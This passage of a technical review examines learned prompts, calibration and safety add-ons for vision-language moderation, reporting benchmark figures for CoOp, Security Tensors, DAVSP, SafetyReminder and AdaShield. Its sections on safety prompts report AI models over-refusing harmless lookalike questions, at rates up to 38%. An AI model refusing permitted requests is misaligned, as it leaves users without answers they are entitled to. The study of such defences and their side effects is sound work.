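The best-known measurements come from image recognition, with classes such as flowers, cars and textures. CoOp (Context Optimization) replaces the words "a photo of a" with $M$ learned vectors $u_1,\dots,u_M$ and keeps the class name after them. The frozen text encoder $g$ then produces the text vector for class $c$:

$$t_c = g(u_1,\dots,u_M,e_c)$$

where $e_c$ is the embedding of the class name. All classes share the learned vectors. Q16 has no place for a name, so adding a category means training a new vector, whereas a CoOp user can type a new name after the learned context and get a classifier for it immediately.

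In *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022) tested how well learned prompts work on unseen classes. They split the classes in each of 11 datasets in half and trained a four-vector prompt on 16 pictures per class from one half. They measured accuracy on each half separately, and in a further test let the model choose among all the classes. The scores below are percentages averaged over the datasets.

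| Method | Trained classes | Untrained classes | All classes together |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with hand-written prompts | 69.34 | 74.22 | 65.22 |
| CoOp | 82.69 | 63.22 | 65.55 |
| CoCoOp | 80.47 | 71.69 | 69.13 |

CoOp's side effect is an 11-point drop in accuracy on untrained classes, from CLIP's 74.22% to 63.22%. Zhou and colleagues also point to the gap of almost 20 points between CoOp's accuracy on trained and untrained classes, but that partly reflects a difference in difficulty between the two sets of classes, since CLIP itself scores differently on them. When the model had to choose among all classes, the gains on trained classes and the losses on untrained ones nearly cancelled, so training barely changed average accuracy.

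Accuracy on classes not used in training fell on all 11 datasets. The drop was 21.5 points for human actions and 18.7 for textures, but only 0.3 for ImageNet. One possible reason is that the ImageNet prompt was trained on 500 classes, which leaves less room for a context that suits only a few of them. If so, a safety classifier with only two labels or a dozen harm types would leave more room for such a context.

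The comparison is somewhat unfair to CoOp because CLIP's hand-written prompts were tuned intensively on all the classes in the test data, including those CoOp never saw. A developer writing a prompt for an unknown future category can't tune it this way, so some of the 11 points may come from an unusually good baseline.

The figures also vary between papers. On untrained classes, CoOp scores 61.74% in *Understanding and Mitigating Miscalibration in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Li and Wei, 2025), 68.32% in *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues, 2026), and 67.99% in a survey, *Generalizable Prompt Learning of CLIP* (Cui, Xiao and colleagues, 2025). All four papers show a loss against CLIP, somewhere between 6 and 13 points.

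Zhou and colleagues attribute the loss to overfitting to the trained classes. In their example, a prompt trained on scenes such as "arrival gate" and "cathedral" does poorly on "wind farm". Training favors any context that moves the trained names' vectors closer to the matching pictures. That context also moves the vector for "wind farm", but there are no wind farm pictures in training to test whether the new vector matches them.

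CoCoOp, the proposed remedy, makes the context depend on the image. A small network turns the image's vector into an extra vector and adds it to each learned context vector. This recovered 8.5 of the 11 points lost on untrained classes but lowered accuracy on trained classes by 2.2 points. The extra parameters don't explain the gain. On ImageNet's untrained classes, a CoOp prompt with 60 vectors, almost as large as CoCoOp, scored 65.3%, compared with 67.9% for the four-vector prompt and 70.4% for CoCoOp.

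CoCoOp is slower than CoOp because it has to run every label through the text encoder again for each picture, while CoOp lets the company compute each label's text vector once and store it. CoCoOp still scored below CLIP on untrained classes in 7 of the 11 datasets.

How far these results apply to safety depends on the labels. Suppose the marketplace trains a context for "nudity", "gore", "firearms" and "ordinary goods", and a year later adds "threatening note" by typing the name. Zhou and colleagues tested this situation, so the marketplace should expect to lose accuracy on the new category. It could use a hand-written prompt for that category, which gives exactly the base model's text vector, but the resulting similarities may not be on the same scale as those from the learned prompt.

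If the only labels are "safe" and "unsafe", a threatening note is new content that falls under an existing label. Another test is closer to this case. Zhou and colleagues trained CoOp on ImageNet and tested it on four altered versions of the dataset, including sketches, with classes it had seen in training. CoOp beat CLIP on all four, by 1.3 to 3.4 points. A learned safety prompt may therefore handle a drawing of a gun better than a kind of harm missing from its training, though neither experiment used safety labels.

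### Newer methods

Learning prompts no longer always lowers CLIP's score on untrained classes. Cui and colleagues list 16 methods of learning prompts for CLIP, published up to early 2025, with results on the same 11 datasets. Ten score above CLIP's 74.22% on untrained classes. The best, CoPrompt, reaches 77.23%, with 84.00% on trained classes. The six below CLIP include CoOp, CoCoOp, KgCoOp and ProGrad.

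Wang and colleagues report a higher figure for PromptKD, a distillation method, which scored 79.80% on unseen classes against 74.32% for CLIP. In 2026, Sharifdeen and colleagues tested three methods in detail, and only MaPLe did better on unseen classes than CLIP without further training, scoring 75.17% against 74.30%. A newer method can improve on CLIP for such classes, but a developer who picks one of the older, simpler methods may lose accuracy.

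Most of the ten methods that score above CLIP also add learned prompts to the image encoder, which changes the picture vectors. This is a drawback if the marketplace also uses the same model to search its catalogue. Reusing the vectors from the screening run would affect the search results, so it would have to run the image encoder a second time with the prompts detached. Text-only methods such as TCP, which scores 75.36% on untrained classes, leave the picture vectors unchanged.

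### Why the confidence goes wrong

CLIP with hand-written prompts is fairly well calibrated. Learned prompts change its accuracy and also disturb the match between its confidence and accuracy. Wang and colleagues found that whether the model becomes overconfident or underconfident depends on the training method. The table gives calibration errors in percentage points.

| Method | Trained classes | Untrained classes | Measured by |
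|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with hand-written prompts | 3.58 | 4.61 | Wang and colleagues |
| CoOp | 3.07 | 14.58 | Wang and colleagues |
| KgCoOp | 5.82 | 4.48 | Wang and colleagues |
| CoOp with outlier regularization | 2.67 | 6.49 | Wang and colleagues |
| CoOp | 6.35 | 12.45 | Sharifdeen and colleagues |
| CoOp with margin and moment terms | 2.93 | 4.79 | Sharifdeen and colleagues |

The cross-entropy loss explains CoOp's result. It falls when a picture's vector is closer to the correct text vector and further from all the others. Training can't change the picture vectors, so it spreads the text vectors apart. Wang and colleagues measured this spread as the average distance from each text vector to its nearest neighbours. The distance rose sharply after CoOp training. It also rose for untrained classes, because they share the learned context.

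The formula for two labels shows why spreading the text vectors apart raises confidence. The length of $t_U-t_S$ is $\sqrt{2-2\cos\theta}$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the vectors. If training lowers their cosine from 0.80 to 0.55, the difference becomes 1.5 times as long. If its direction stays the same, every picture's gap also becomes 1.5 times as large. A gap of 0.02 becomes 0.03, which raises the probability for the same picture from 88% to 95%.

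The higher confidence is justified on trained classes because accuracy has risen too, but the model becomes overconfident on untrained classes, where accuracy has stayed the same or fallen.

KgCoOp instead leaves the model underconfident on the classes it was trained on. It adds a penalty that keeps the learned text vectors close to those from hand-written prompts, which stops them from spreading apart. Confidence stays near CLIP's level on all classes, but accuracy on the trained ones still rises by more than ten points.

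The two papers disagree about CoOp's calibration on trained classes. Wang and colleagues found good calibration, while Sharifdeen and colleagues found an error twice as large, which they attribute to underconfidence. Much of the difference comes from one aircraft dataset, where CoOp's error was 25.7 points. Excluding it lowers the average error from 6.35 points over eleven datasets to 4.41 over ten. The evidence for overconfidence on untrained classes is much stronger, since both papers found errors at least two and a half times CLIP's.

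### Two remedies for overconfidence

Dynamic Outlier Regularization (DOR), the method that Wang and colleagues propose, limits the spread only for words outside the training task. It takes nouns from WordNet, a database of over 150,000 English words, removes the names of the trained classes and keeps the nouns most similar to them. At each training step it draws a random batch of $B$ nouns and adds this penalty to the cross-entropy loss, with an adjustable weight:

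$$L_{\text{DOR}} = 1-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\cos\left(t'_b,\,t_b\right)$$

Here $t'_b$ is the text vector of noun $b$ with the learned context, and $t_b$ is its vector with a hand-written prompt. The penalty is zero if the learned context leaves these nouns' vectors unchanged. The vectors of the trained classes can still change, so the method avoids KgCoOp's underconfidence.

With CoOp, DOR cut the calibration error on untrained classes from 14.58 to 6.49 and raised accuracy on them from 61.74% to 72.01%. Accuracy on trained classes stayed at about 83%. DOR narrowed the gap to CLIP on untrained classes but did not close it.

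The choice of nouns made little difference unless they were the names of the test classes. The error was 7.09 with similar nouns, 7.33 with random ones and 7.72 with the least similar, but 4.34 with the test class names. A marketplace could therefore include the names of harm types it might add later. If it guessed wrong, ordinary nouns would still give much of the benefit.

DOR needs a prompt with a slot for a class name. A Q16 classifier has no such slot, so its developer would have to directly limit how far the two text vectors move, and might then run into the same problem as KgCoOp.

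Sharifdeen and colleagues published their alternative in February 2026. It adds two terms to the cross-entropy loss. For each training picture, the margin $m_i$ is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The first term rewards a large average margin and penalises variation between pictures:

$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\alpha\,\operatorname{mean}(m_i) + \beta\,\operatorname{Var}(m_i)$$

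The second term compares the learned text vectors as a group with CLIP's original ones. It penalises differences in their mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how the vectors spread in each direction:

$$L_{\text{moment}} = \lVert\mu-\mu_0\rVert^2 + \lVert\Sigma-\Sigma_0\rVert_F^2$$

The subscript 0 marks values for the original vectors, and the subscript $F$ means the norm sums the squares of all entries. Individual text vectors can still move as long as the group keeps its centre and spread.

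With CoOp, the two terms together lowered the average calibration error on untrained classes from 12.45 to 4.79, and the error fell on 9 of the 11 datasets. On trained classes, the average fell from 6.35 to 2.93, but the error rose on five datasets and much of the average improvement came from the aircraft dataset.

Most of the improvement on untrained classes seems to come from the moment term. In a test with MaPLe, the paper reports an average error of 5.09 with the margin term alone, but its figures for the ten datasets average 6.15, the same as MaPLe with neither term. Adding the moment term reduced the error to 4.48. This fits the researchers' warning that rewarding large margins can increase confidence in wrong answers.

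The final errors, 6.49 for DOR and 4.79 for the newer method, don't show which is better, because the two teams started from CoOp baselines with different errors and the main comparisons by Sharifdeen and colleagues don't include DOR. The relative reductions are closer, at 55% for DOR and 62% for the newer method.

### What overconfidence does to a moderation threshold

Suppose the marketplace automatically blocks an upload when the probability of "unsafe" is at least 95%, approves it at 5% or less, and sends everything else to moderators. At a temperature of 0.01, an upload reaches the 95% threshold when its cosine similarity to the "unsafe" prompt is 0.029 higher than its similarity to the "safe" prompt.

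If training widened every gap by half, as in the example with two text vectors, the system would block the helmet with the Nazi emblem and let a handwritten threat appear on the site. Before the change, both would have gone to a moderator. The helmet had a gap of 0.02 and a score of 88%, and its gap would grow to 0.03. The threat had a gap of −0.02, and its score would fall from 12% to just under 5%.

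Every upload that used to score between 88% and 95%, or between 5% and 12%, now skips review. If the old scores were well calibrated, about 8 or 9 in every 100 newly blocked uploads are harmless, and a similar share of the newly approved ones are harmful. The company may welcome the change at first, because the moderators' queue gets shorter.

Stretching all the gaps doesn't change the order of the scores, so a higher threshold could undo the effect. In this example, the company would need 98.8% instead of 95%. But on uploads like the training examples, the higher scores match higher accuracy, so 95% is still the right threshold. Raising it would send many correctly labelled pictures to moderators, and the company can't reliably tell which threshold each upload needs.

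Calibrating on ordinary uploads has the same problem. Temperature scaling fits one number on held-out labelled data and divides all the scores by it. In tests by Sharifdeen and colleagues, it gave CoOp a calibration error of 2.96 on trained classes, as good as their own method, but the error on untrained classes was still 9.45.

Suppose the system blocks 1,000 unfamiliar uploads with an average confidence of 95%. With perfect calibration, 50 of these blocks would be mistakes. If confidence exceeds accuracy by the 14.58 percentage points measured for CoOp, 196 would be mistakes, and with the 6.49 points measured for CoOp with DOR, 115 would be. These figures are rough illustrations, because calibration error is an average over all confidence levels and the measurements come from recognising objects, scenes and actions.

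Underconfidence does less harm than overconfidence in content moderation. If the model is right 95% of the time but its confidence is 89%, the picture goes to a moderator who agrees with the label. The company pays for the extra review, but no seller loses a listing and no threat gets through.

Setting the threshold from a measured false-alarm rate protects the company only on uploads like the ones it measured. The most direct check is to label a few hundred unfamiliar pictures that the system would have automatically blocked or approved, and count the mistakes.

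### Testing safety on safe inputs

Other researchers change CLIP so that it avoids unsafe content in search and image generation. In *Safe Vision-Language Models via Unsafe Weights Manipulation* (WACV 2026), D'Incà, Peruzzo and colleagues argue that earlier tests of such models looked only at unsafe inputs. Their test, SafeGround, also includes safe ones.

SafeGround uses sets of four items: a harmless caption, a picture matching it, a harmful version of the caption and a picture matching that version. Given a caption, the model chooses between the two pictures, and given a picture, it chooses between the two captions. It scores a point for choosing the harmless one. In the earlier test, the model had to find the one correct harmless item in a whole collection, so it could do badly just because it was poor at searching.

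| Query | CLIP | Safe-CLIP | Unsafe Weights Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless caption | 73.1% | 50.1% | 71.2% |
| Harmful caption | 5.2% | 19.0% | 11.7% |
| Harmless picture | 87.4% | 81.5% | 91.4% |
| Harmful picture | 7.6% | 34.1% | 20.5% |

Safe-CLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on such sets, did better than CLIP on harmful queries and worse on harmless ones. Given a harmless caption, it picked the harmless picture only 50.1% of the time, which is no better than chance. Its average accuracy on 17 ordinary recognition datasets fell from 72.7% to 54.2%. Testing only on harmful queries would have missed these losses.

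D'Incà and colleagues conclude that training-based methods make a model less safe on safe inputs, but Safe-CLIP is the only such method in their main comparison. Their alternative, Unsafe Weights Manipulation, involves no training. It estimates how strongly each weight responds to harmful content compared with harmless content, then reverses the sign of a small group of weights with the highest ratios. The modified model's recognition accuracy was 61.3%, higher than Safe-CLIP's but 11.4 points below unchanged CLIP's.

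All the safety methods in the comparison change CLIP's weights. Safe-CLIP does so by fine-tuning, two baselines by pruning, and Unsafe Weights Manipulation by reversing signs. None of them produces a safety label. The size of the damage is therefore weak evidence about the side effects of a learned prompt on a frozen model.

A high SafeGround score on harmful queries can also be bad for a classifier. CLIP scores only 5.2% on harmful captions because it nearly always matches them to the harmful picture, and a classifier depends on that ability. Safe-CLIP places about a third of harmful pictures closer to the harmless caption than to the harmful one, so a classifier built on it might have more trouble flagging those pictures.

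The test's design is still useful for classifiers. The marketplace could collect pairs of pictures that differ only in the harmful element, such as a shelf of kitchenware with and without a handgun on it. It would count a pair as correct only when the classifier labels the harmful picture unsafe and the other safe.

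## Safety prompts that stay on: effects on harmless questions

CLIP doesn't generate text, so tests of its learned prompts can't show how a safety prompt affects answers to harmless questions. The closest evidence comes from methods that train a small addition to the input so that a frozen generative model refuses harmful requests but still answers harmless ones.

These additions are trained to make the model refuse harmful requests, unlike a classifier's prompt. Their training usually also includes harmless questions with proper answers, which limits the damage to such answers. A prompt trained only on safety labels gets no such examples, so these results probably understate how much a classifier's prompt would harm answer quality. They probably also overstate how often it would make the model refuse harmless questions, because it isn't trained to produce refusals.

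### Security Tensors: training on the base model's own answers

A VLM may refuse a harmful request in writing but comply when the harm is in the picture. In *Security Tensors as a Cross-Modal Bridge*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained two alternative additions to the input that trigger the model's existing refusals for harmful pictures too. One is a soft prompt of 100 or 300 vectors placed between the picture and the question. The other is a fixed pattern of numbers, the same size as the preprocessed picture, which the system adds to every picture.

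The training set has 1,000 pairs of a picture and a question. In 400, the picture shows gore, an insulting gesture, a gun or pornography, and the target answer is a refusal. Another 400 are harmless pairs with similarly worded questions. For example, "How can you make someone into this in reality?" goes with a harmful picture, and "How can you train someone to pilot this in reality?" goes with a picture of an aeroplane. The other 200 are ordinary questions with pictures.

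For the 600 harmless pairs, the target is whatever the base model would have answered. With $p_0$ for the base model's output probabilities and $p_\delta$ for the probabilities with the addition $\delta$ attached, the loss is

$$L(\delta) = \operatorname{mean}_{\text{harmful}}\left[-\ln p_\delta(\text{refusal})\right] + \operatorname{mean}_{\text{harmless}}\left[\mathrm{KL}(p_\delta \,\|\, p_0)\right]$$

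The second term penalises side effects directly, but only on the 600 training examples, so the effect on other questions needs testing.

The table shows the results for three models. MM-Vet has about 220 open-ended questions that test recognition, reading, knowledge, writing, spatial awareness and maths, and its maximum score is 100.

| Model | Addition | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | MM-Vet |
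|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | none | 24.8% | 0.25% | 51.3 |
| | soft prompt | 81.9% | 0.50% | 50.7 |
| | image pattern | 84.2% | 7.75% | 47.4 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | none | 19.0% | 0.50% | 45.7 |
| | soft prompt | 65.6% | 1.75% | 44.1 |
| | image pattern | 64.5% | 5.75% | 43.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | none | 7.7% | 0% | 30.9 |
| | soft prompt | 52.0% | 1.50% | 29.7 |
| | image pattern | 49.5% | 6.25% | 29.4 |

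The soft prompt did little harm on these tests. On the Llama model, it raised the number of refusals from one to two out of 400 harmless requests. The image pattern caused 31 refusals, which Li and colleagues suggest may be because it alters the picture itself. However, this was a fairly easy test, because the 400 requests came from the same collection as the 200 ordinary training questions.

A harder test gave much worse results. Li and colleagues paired pictures of flowers and fruit with new harmless questions worded like the harmful ones. The Llama model refused 38% of them with the soft prompt and 35% with the image pattern. The rates were 16.5% and 14.5% for Qwen-VL-Chat, and 4.5% and 20.5% for LLaVA-1.5. There are no figures for the base models on these questions, so the exact size of the side effect is unknown. But without either addition, the Llama model refuses only a quarter of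 harmful requests, so it is unlikely to refuse many of these harmless questions.

If 5% of the marketplace's customers worded their questions this way, then at the Llama model's refusal rates, the soft prompt would make the model refuse about 2.4% of all harmless questions. Those customers would receive four fifths of the refusals.

The lookalikes were an essential part of the training set. Without them, the Llama model with a soft prompt refused 15% of ordinary requests and 91% of the lookalikes left out of training. It also refused 51% of harmful requests instead of 82%. The soft prompt had mostly learned to react to the wording of the question. A classifier's prompt could easily learn to do the same, since the marketplace's 3,000 uploads all come with the same screening instruction and contain no contrasting questions.

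Li and colleagues also compared the Llama model's internal vectors with and without each addition. The vectors for harmful inputs changed more than those for harmless ones, and the gap widened between roughly layers 9 and 20. The vectors for harmless inputs still changed somewhat, as the attention formula predicts for any attached prompt.

### DAVSP: a trained border around the picture

To avoid altering the photograph's content, *DAVSP* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) shrinks the photograph and puts a trained border 30 pixels wide around it. On a 336-pixel square input, the size LLaVA-1.5 uses, the border takes up about a third of the area, so the washing instructions on a label would reach the model in less detail.

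Training relies on a direction inside the model that separates harmful from harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues averaged the internal vectors of 470 harmful requests that the model already refused, subtracted the average for 470 harmless ones, and scaled the difference to length one. For a new request with internal vector $h$, the harmfulness score is $s = v\cdot h$, where $v$ is this direction. The loss for one training example is

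$$L = \begin{cases}\max(0,\ \mu_+ - s) & \text{if harmful}\\ \max(0,\ s-\mu_-) & \text{if harmless}\end{cases}\ +\ 0.1\,L_{\text{answer}}$$

The thresholds $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average scores of the original harmful and harmless groups. Once an example is on the correct side of its threshold, the first part of the loss stops pushing it. An earlier version without thresholds pushed the two groups apart indefinitely and severely damaged answers to harmless questions. The second part, $L_{\text{answer}}$, is the cross-entropy on a reference answer, so it doesn't specifically preserve the base model's original answer.

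The border's training set had 600 harmful requests that had succeeded against the base model and only 100 harmless ones, which came from MM-Vet. All the main comparisons use the border together with AdaShield-S, a hand-written safety instruction, so the table also includes results for the instruction alone. MME is a large set of yes-or-no questions, LLaVA-Bench has 60 open-ended questions, and FigStep consists of harmful instructions written as text in images.

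| Model | Addition | MM-Vet | MME | LLaVA-Bench | FigStep requests resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | none | 39.2 | 1,818 | 69.8 | 43.0% |
| | instruction | 38.7 | 1,538 | 62.3 | 44.2% |
| | instruction and border | 39.1 | 1,602 | 63.6 | 84.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | none | 63.2 | 2,288 | 83.0 | 73.6% |
| | instruction | 61.4 | 2,096 | 73.6 | 96.8% |
| | instruction and border | 61.6 | 2,146 | 75.2 | 99.2% |

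Customers would get the instruction and border together, and this combination lowered LLaVA's MME score by 12% and Qwen's by 6%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their method causes no significant loss of usefulness. That holds when the baseline is the instruction alone, because adding the border slightly improved all three scores.

The MM-Vet score barely changed, but it is the weakest evidence of the three because the border was trained on 100 of the benchmark's questions, leaving 118 for the test. The main results also include no refusal rate for harmless requests, so the lost MME points could come from refusals or from wrong answers.

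### SafetyReminder: a soft prompt in the middle of an answer

Tang, Xin and colleagues noticed in *SafetyReminder* that a model tricked into a harmful answer often adds a warning at the end. Their method prompts the model to reconsider sooner. After every 16 tokens of an answer, the system adds a soft prompt of four learned vectors to the text, and a small classifier scores the model's final-layer vector. If the score is above 0.8, the soft prompt stays and steers the model towards a refusal. Otherwise the system removes it and the answer continues.

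The soft prompt's training set has 256 harmful and 256 harmless examples, each with the start of an answer already written. The loss is

$$L = -\ln p(\text{refusal}\mid\text{harmful start}) - \ln p(\text{rest of answer}\mid\text{harmless start}) + 0.05\,L_{\text{cls}}$$

All the probabilities are computed with the soft prompt inserted. The harmless examples train the model to respond as it would without the prompt, and $L_{\text{cls}}$ helps the classifier distinguish harmful inputs from harmless ones.

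The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 76.1% to 5.0% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 50.0% to 4.7% on Qwen2-VL-7B. MM-Vet scores barely changed, from 27.9 to 28.0 on LLaVA and from 52.3 to 52.6 on Qwen. Refusals of MM-Vet questions rose from 2.3% to 3.7% on LLaVA (about three more questions) and from 3.7% to 4.1% on Qwen (about one more).

The earlier preprint, *The Safety Reminder*, used different training data and found a larger side effect. Qwen2-VL-7B's MM-Vet score fell from 59.0 to 55.8, and its refusal rate rose from 1.4% to 4.6%. The preprint also reports the classifier's precision and recall on 400 harmful and 400 harmless requests, which can be used to calculate a false alarm rate of 10% to 14% on the harmless ones, depending on the model. A single alarm anywhere in the answer counted as a false alarm for that request. A 256-token answer has 16 checks, so longer answers are more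 likely to trigger one.

The same preprint measures how a soft prompt affects answers to ordinary questions when it stays attached, which the object-detection study did not measure. As a baseline, the researchers trained an ordinary soft prompt of eight vectors on the same data and placed it before every user's question. Freezing Qwen2-VL-7B's weights didn't prevent forgetting here, as its MM-Vet score fell from 59.0 to 31.3 and its score for reading text fell from 63.4 to 19.5.

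Refusals explain only part of the 27.7-point loss. They rose by 16 percentage points, so they removed at most 16 points, even if the base model had answered all of those questions perfectly. At least 11 or 12 points must have come from worse answers.

The effect varied by model. The same kind of prompt raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score from 31.4 to 35.5, and the researchers suggest that it helps weak models but can overfit on strong ones. The training looks excessive, since 16,000 steps with four examples each amount to about 52 passes through 1,227 examples.

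Including 1,000 harmless examples in the training data didn't protect Qwen either. Their targets were reference answers, whereas Security Tensors used the base model's own probabilities as targets, and its soft prompts lowered MM-Vet scores by at most 1.6 points. The choice of targets may explain part of the gap, but the two studies also differ in models, prompt length and data.

### Hand-written safety prompts

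A developer can also write a safety instruction in words and attach it to every request. The usual baseline for this approach is AdaShield, which has one version with a fixed instruction and another that picks a suitable instruction from a prepared collection. The model is told to check the picture for harm before answering, and it often refuses more harmless questions than it does with the learned prompts.

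| Model | MM-Vet, without and with AdaShield | Harmless requests refused, without and with | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 51.3 → 43.4 | 0.25% → 37.25% | Li and colleagues |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 45.7 → 40.4 | 0.50% → 29.50% | Li and colleagues |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 31.4 → 22.8 | 0.46% → 29.36% | *The Safety Reminder* |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 59.0 → 48.5 | 1.38% → 26.15% | *The Safety Reminder* |

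The effect of a safety prompt on harmless questions depends heavily on its wording and set-up. On Qwen2-VL-7B, the version that picks from a collection lowered the MM-Vet score by 10.5 points in *The Safety Reminder* but by only 1.6 in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. A different hand-written prompt, Self-Reminder, raised the same model's score from 52.3 to 55.9 in the tests by Tang and colleagues, but optimised attacks on pictures still succeeded 95.4% of the time.

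In ECSO, the model first answers normally and then checks whether its answer is safe. If it flags the answer as unsafe, the system replaces the picture with a written caption and the model answers again. A harmless question should therefore keep its original answer unless the model wrongly flags that answer.

*Risk Awareness Injection* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that AdaShield and ECSO both lower the scores of a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B. On the cognition part of MME, the model scored 663.92 with no defence, 644.37 with AdaShield (a 2.9% loss) and 639.52 with ECSO (a 3.7% loss). On MM-Vet, it scored 60.1, 57.0 and 55.3, respectively.

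These figures deserve little weight because independent measurements would be unlikely to produce such regular numbers. The same table gives LLaVA-1.6-7B exactly the same losses on cognition, 19.55 points with AdaShield and 24.40 with ECSO, although its starting score is less than half as high. The losses on several other parts of MME also match to two decimal places. In the safety results, AdaShield's attack success rates on MM-SafetyBench are 45% of the undefended model's rate in nearly every category for all three models.

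Zhang and colleagues found no MME loss from ECSO on LLaVA-1.5-13B, and they also used it to decide when to apply the instruction and border. The MME score was 1,822 when the system applied them only after ECSO had judged the first answer unsafe, compared with 1,602 when they were always on. Safety changed little with this routing. The model resisted 97.2% of the hardest MM-SafetyBench requests, down from 98.7%, and 86.8% of FigStep requests, up from 84.2%. This is the most direct evidence here for detaching a safety prompt during ordinary use, because both conditions use the same instruction and border. Routing requires a self-check for every answer and at least one more answer for each request that fails it.

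### Distilling a guarded chat model into a prompt

The marketplace might hope to replace a separate safety classifier with a learned prompt. In *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings*, Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues (2026) tried this with text-only models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. They started with a system in which a guard model checks a chat model's replies. The system shows the user any reply the guard classifies as safe, unchanged, and replaces the others with a fixed refusal. They trained a soft prompt to make the chat model alone behave like the whole system.

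The training prompts need no safety labels, because the guard classifies the chat model's replies. When it classifies a reply as safe, the target is the base model's own reply, much as in Security Tensors. The guard's errors also affect the targets, so wrongly flagging a harmless reply trains the chat model to over-refuse.

The method aims to minimise the total variation distance $D_{\text{TV}}$ between the replies of the guarded system, $p$, and those of the prompted model, $q$. For any score $\phi$ of a reply $r$ that lies between −1 and 1, Alfarra and colleagues prove that

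$$\left|\mathbb{E}_p[\phi(r)]-\mathbb{E}_q[\phi(r)]\right| \le 2\,D_{\text{TV}}(p,q)$$

If the score is 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else, the factor of 2 isn't needed. A distance of 0.03 would then guarantee that the refusal rate differs from the guarded system's by at most 3 percentage points.

The guarantee is weaker in practice than it sounds. Training can make the distance small on prompts like the training ones (10,000 from BeaverTails or 5,000 from ToxiGen, both safety datasets), but it doesn't do so for harmless questions, such as ones about lamps. Differences also build up over a long reply. If the next-token probabilities differ by 1% at each step, the distance can reach 63% over 100 tokens. Training also uses an easier objective based on log-probabilities, so the bound helps only if someone measures the distance afterwards.

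Alfarra and colleagues used only text tests, measuring usefulness on IFEval, GSM8K's maths problems and MMLU's exam questions. They report that their soft prompt balanced safety and usefulness better than LoRA adapters or steering vectors, which are fixed vectors added to a model's internal activations. The soft prompt added under 1% to memory and under 10% to computation, whereas a second model roughly doubles both.

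### How far to trust "utility preserved"

Much of the evidence that VLMs remain as useful comes from MM-Vet, which has too few questions to detect a modest loss. If 11% of its answers switched between right and wrong, as in the earlier example with 1,000 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the change in score would extend about 4.4 points in each direction, or about 6 points with the 118 questions left for DAVSP. These widths are approximate because MM-Vet gives partial credit. SafetyReminder's gain of 0.3 points on Qwen is therefore consistent with a real loss of several points.

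The scores also depend on which language model grades the answers and on other test settings. Qwen2-VL-7B with no defence scored 59.0 in *The Safety Reminder* and 52.3 in the later conference version. That gap is bigger than most of the side effects, so only scores from the same study are worth comparing.

Average scores can hide both gains and losses. With SafetyReminder, Qwen's reading score rose by 1.7 points and its spatial score by 1.5, while its writing score fell by 2.4 and its knowledge score by 1.8. Self-Reminder raised the same model's overall score by 3.6 points, but also raised its refusal rate from 3.7% to 5.5%. A user who is refused an answer they used to get is worse off, even if the average rises. The main results for all three learned methods don't show how many answers changed, although this would be easy to calculate from MME's yes-or-no questions.

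The biggest gap in the evidence concerns harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Of the three methods, only Security Tensors has a published refusal rate on such requests, and it was up to 76 times the rate on ordinary requests. Tang and colleagues used 600 paired prompts with similar text and different pictures to study the model's internal vectors, but did not use them to count refusals.

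Even the harmless lookalike questions in Security Tensors resemble harmful requests only in their wording. None of these tests measures how often an attached safety prompt makes a model refuse a harmless question about a picture that looks dangerous, such as one of a toy gun or a kitchen knife. The marketplace would have to measure that with its own photographs and its customers' questions.

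## Adapters: errors on unfamiliar content and loss of other skills

Attaching a LoRA adapter can make a model mislabel unfamiliar content and lose other skills. The evidence on mislabelling comes from tests on hateful memes and text prompts. The evidence on lost skills comes mostly from teaching VLMs to count, read clocks and recognise birds, and from adapters on text models.

### Hateful memes from another dataset

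Mei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Fine-Tuning of Large Multimodal Models for Hateful Meme Detection*, trained LoRA adapters to label memes (pictures with a caption written across them) as "benign" or "hateful". They used LLaVA-1.5-7B and the 2- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2-VL. The training resembles the marketplace's because the only target is the one-word label.

The study covers six datasets that use different definitions of harm. HatefulMemes, for example, contains racist, sexist and religious hate, while HarMeme contains political memes about COVID-19. To test performance on unfamiliar content, the researchers trained on HatefulMemes and tested on the other five datasets, then trained on HarMeme and tested on HatefulMemes. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2-VL-7B in percent.

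| Test dataset | Base model | Adapter trained on another dataset | Adapter trained on the same dataset | Proposed remedy, trained on another dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HatefulMemes | 63.2 | 64.1 | 78.6 | 69.3 |
| HarMeme | 64.1 | 55.2 | 85.9 | 81.7 |
| MAMI | 58.5 | 61.9 | 72.4 | 75.6 |
| Harm-P | 55.5 | 54.7 | 85.9 | 64.5 |
| MultiOFF | 63.4 | 63.1 | 67.8 | 63.8 |
| PrideMM | 65.3 | 64.5 | 75.1 | 69.3 |

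Training on one dataset did not consistently improve performance on the others. Mei and colleagues count Qwen2-VL-7B as worse on four of the six (HarMeme, MAMI, Harm-P and MultiOFF). Its accuracy fell by a large amount only on HarMeme. It fell by less than a point on Harm-P and MultiOFF, and rose by 3.4 points on MAMI.

The adapted model still did worse on MAMI because its AUC fell from 76.2% to 71.1%, meaning it ranked hateful memes above benign ones less reliably. On HarMeme, by contrast, accuracy fell by 8.9 points but AUC by only 1.8, which suggests that the model ordered the memes almost as well as before and mainly moved its cut-off between the two answers. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on HarMeme stayed at about 48.5% while its AUC fell from 71.4% to 61.9%. A developer who checks only accuracy or only AUC could therefore miss a loss.

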